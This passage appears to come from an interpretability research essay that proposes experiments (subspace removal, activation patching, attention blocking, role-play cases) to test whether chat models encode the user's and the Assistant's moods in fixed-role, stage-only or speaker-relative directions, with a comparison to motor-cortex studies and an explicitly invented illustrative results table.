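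The following numbers are invented. Each cell shows the percentage of correct answers about the Assistant's mood, followed by the percentage about the user's. Guessing would get 50% right on either.

| Removed from the reply | Fixed-role | Stage-only | Speaker-relative | None of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 / 80 | 90 / 55 | 90 / 80 | 90 / 80 |
| Random subspace of equal size | 89 / 79 | 89 / 55 | 89 / 79 | 89 / 79 |
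| Subspace for the user's mood | 88 / 57 | 60 / 54 | 60 / 78 | 70 / 65 |
| Subspace for the Assistant's mood | 60 / 78 | 89 / 55 | 88 / 57 | 70 / 65 |

Fixed roles and speaker-relative directions both produce double dissociations, with opposite patterns, while stage-only separation produces a single dissociation. Under stage-only separation, the reply holds no lasting copy of the user's mood, so answers about the user are near chance before any subspace is removed, helped only slightly by clues in the reply's wording. The subspace for the Assistant's mood on the user's tokens would be fitted to noise, so removing it has no more effect than removing a random one.

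We can summarise each column in one number. Let $a_1$ and $u_1$ be the accuracies for the Assistant's and the user's mood after removing the user's subspace, and $a_2$ and $u_2$ those after removing the Assistant's. Then

$$D = (a_2 - a_1) + (u_1 - u_2)$$

is −49 for fixed roles, 28 for stage-only separation, 49 for speaker-relative directions and 0 for the last column. With 400 separate conversations behind each accuracy, the 95% interval around 49 would be about ±9.

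The last column could arise if the directions rotate by 45 degrees between the turns. On the reply's tokens, the subspace for the user's mood would then hold the sum of the two moods, $a+u$, and the subspace for the Assistant's mood would hold their difference, $a-u$. With the sum removed, the model can still answer both questions when the moods differ, but it has to guess when they match, because the difference is then zero. If the moods match in half of the conversations, accuracy falls halfway to chance, from 90 to 70 and from 80 to 65. Removing the difference instead would cause errors when the moods differ. If either removal had simply damaged the model's ability to recognize emotions, we would expect errors whether or not the moods match, and also on a question about a third person's mood.

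Removing random subspaces is a weak control. In 5,000 dimensions, ten random directions contain on average only 0.2% of a vector's squared length, so removing them will hardly change anything. A stricter control would draw random directions from those along which the activations vary most, and remove as much variance as removing the tested subspace does.

The model can also still infer a calm reply's mood from its words when it reads the question. Blocking the question's access to the whole reply would show the largest possible drop.

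Without the fourth step, the model could use attention to read the anger from the complaint itself, and removing $q$ would then change nothing even if the directions were speaker-relative. Bogdan and Lindsey saw something like this for traits, when changing the previous-character copy didn't affect answers to direct questions. Neither they nor Sofroniew and colleagues report removing either subspace from a reply.

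### Moving a state from the user's turn into the reply

Researchers could also patch the user's anger into the Assistant's reply and ask who sounds angry. Copying the whole activation would bring along the topic and the speaker tag, and a tag that means "user" could by itself make the model report an angry user. It is cleaner to copy a difference. The researcher runs two versions of a conversation in which one participant is angry or calm, subtracts the activations at identical words in the user's message, and adds the result to a reply from a conversation in which both are calm:

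$$h'_{\text{reply}} = h_{\text{reply}} + \left(h_{\text{user}}^{\text{angry}} - h_{\text{user}}^{\text{calm}}\right).$$

To isolate the Assistant's mood on the user's turn, the two versions would differ in an earlier Assistant reply and continue with the same user message.

| Difference copied from the user's turn | Fixed-role | Stage-only | Speaker-relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user is angry instead of calm | User sounds angry | Assistant sounds angry | Assistant sounds angry |
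| The Assistant is angry instead of calm | Assistant sounds angry | Nothing changes | User sounds angry |

The question should ask who *sounds* angry, because models often deny that the Assistant has feelings. The model should be able to answer "the user", "the Assistant", "both" or "neither". As controls, researchers should add a difference in something unrelated, such as the topic, and add the anger to tokens outside the reply.

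Attention can weaken the patch's effect, because the model can attend to a calm user message and report a calm user whatever the reply's activations contain. Running the test with and without access to that message would show by how much.

Dokme and Heck did a comparable experiment with facts, replacing the passage where the user mentioned one value with its counterpart from a matched dialogue that mentioned another. All eight models then preferred the new value, and produced it in 58 to 67% of cases instead of 9 to 12%. Substituting random content, an unrelated value or the wrong passage did not reverse the preference. But the user had stated both values, so the experiment did not move a fact from one role to the other.

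The story vectors come somewhat closer for emotions. They were derived from stories about characters who are mostly neither a user nor an Assistant, yet adding the "desperate" vector changes what the Assistant does. This is evidence against fixed roles, but the other two arrangements both predict it.

### A precedent from the motor cortex

Neuroscientists have used subspaces to study how neurons in the motor cortex can prepare a movement without starting it. Elsayed, Lara and colleagues (2016), in *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*, recorded 127 neurons in one monkey and 98 in another as the animals waited for a signal and then reached for a target. They found the ten directions that captured the most variance in each phase. The movement directions captured very little of the preparatory variance, less than random directions drawn from the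 space that the activity occupied. Even so, a linear formula predicted movement activity from preparatory activity with an $R^2$ of 0.95 in one monkey and 0.97 in the other. Studies that compare watching a movement with making one are less consistent. Jiang, Saggar and colleagues (2020), in *Structure in Neural Activity during Observed and Executed Movements*, found a shared subspace that drew on neurons that respond alike in both situations and on neurons that don't. Zhao and Schieber (2025), in *Progressively shifting patterns of co-modulation among premotor cortex neurons*, calculated subspaces for single moments as monkeys handled four objects or watched a person do so. The subspaces for handling and watching were mostly distinct, but the relationships among the patterns for the four objects were partly similar. Chatzimichail, Paschalidis and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic population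 coding of kinematic structure across executed and observed actions*, report partial overlap. Some of the disagreement may come from the methods. Zhao and Schieber point out that earlier studies of preparation and movement optimised their subspaces to be orthogonal, although Elsayed and colleagues also found near-orthogonality between directions calculated separately for each phase. Researchers who study chat models should likewise fit the subspaces for the model's state and the user's separately, without requiring them to be orthogonal.

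The comparison with a transformer fails on memory. Once a movement begins, the preparatory activity dies away, so the information has to pass into the movement subspace before then. A transformer can still attend to every earlier token, which, as Sofroniew and colleagues note, biological recurrent networks can't do. Watching is also a poor match for reading a user's message, because a monkey that watches keeps its arm still, while a language model makes the same kind of next-token prediction on the user's turn and its own.

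### Cutting the reply off from the user's message

Researchers can stop the reply from attending to the user's message by setting the attention weight $A_{ts}$ to zero whenever $t$ is in the reply and $s$ is in the message. Some information would still reach the reply through the "Assistant" label and the colon after it, which have already attended to the message. A thorough test would therefore have three versions, which block the message alone, block the message and the label, or start blocking only after the first 20 tokens of the reply. The reply's text should be fixed and neutral, so that its words don't reveal the user's mood.

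The version with the delayed block tests whether information about the user's mood persists in the reply. Once the block starts, that information can come only from tokens that received it earlier. Passing it from one token to another takes at least one layer, so Qwen3-32B, which has 64 layers, can't pass it along a chain of hundreds of neighbouring tokens. Later tokens would have to get it directly from the colon or the start of the reply.

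If the model relays the mood in this way, a probe along $U$ or $q$ should still detect it long after the block begins. If the model fetches it from the complaint each time, the probe's accuracy should drop to chance almost at once. Under stage-only separation, the probe has no lasting reading to lose, but the score for a word such as "sorry" may still fall because the model can no longer retrieve the complaint. This experiment therefore can't distinguish fixed roles from speaker-relative directions, but it can show whether the model keeps a separate copy of the mood within the reply under either arrangement.

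No such result for moods has appeared in the studies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-32B. In Dokme and Heck's attention-blocking experiment on facts, blocking another value that the user still wanted also measurably affected several models, so they didn't count it as a neutral control. In a complaint, almost every sentence may contribute to the mood, so the control passage should come from earlier small talk.

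The same method could test whether a model still relies on a user's earlier anger after the user calms down. Researchers would block the earlier angry sentence in two conversations that differ only in whether the user later makes peace, and compare how much the score for "angry" falls. If the score falls equally in both, the model relies on the old anger as much as on current anger.

### When people speak for or about someone else

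Ordinary dialogue rarely separates the participant named by the marker, the person whose words these are, and the person they describe. Let their moods be $s_{\text{marker}}$, $s_{\text{voice}}$ and $s_{\text{subject}}$, and suppose that the score along the present-speaker directions is

$$\text{score} = \beta_1 s_{\text{marker}} + \beta_2 s_{\text{voice}} + \beta_3 s_{\text{subject}}.$$

When all three moods belong to one person, we can measure only the sum of the coefficients. To separate them, researchers need conversations such as these:

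| Case | Marker | Voice | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user quotes the Assistant: "I can wait until noon" | User | Assistant | Assistant |
| The Assistant plays a customer: "I've been here since nine" | Assistant | Customer | Customer |
| The Assistant describes the user: "You had been there since nine" | Assistant | Assistant | User |

If the participants' moods vary independently, the quotation gives $\beta_1$ and the description gives $\beta_3$, leaving only $\beta_2$ to be determined. None of the sentences contains an emotion word, and the mood comes from earlier in the conversation. Researchers should also have the speaker say each quoted sentence directly, to separate the effect of the quotation marks from the effect of the words.

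Stage-only and speaker-relative encoding both predict one large coefficient and two near zero, and which one is large shows what counts as the "present speaker" in the model. The two encodings differ in what they predict for the other participant. When the Assistant describes the user and the score follows the user's mood, speaker-relative encoding predicts that the Assistant's mood moves to $q$, while stage-only encoding predicts that the Assistant's mood can't be read at that point.

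Under fixed roles, the Assistant's mood should remain readable along $A$ in all three cases. Role-play is the hardest case for this arrangement. If a calm Assistant plays an angry customer and the anger appears along $A$, then $A$ tracks whichever character the Assistant is voicing rather than the Assistant's own state. The customer may be furious but polite, which could produce a low anger score. Sofroniew and colleagues found a representation of "deflected" emotion for characters who stay outwardly calm when we would expect anger, so researchers should check for it before they interpret a low score.

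Recall by attention predicts that $\beta_3$ at the word "you" in the Assistant's description is near zero in early layers and grows in later ones, as the emotion scores at "her" do in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The self-descriptions in Bogdan and Lindsey's study don't test this, because a participant who describes "Me" is both speaker and subject. Neither study compares the Assistant describing the user with the user describing the Assistant.
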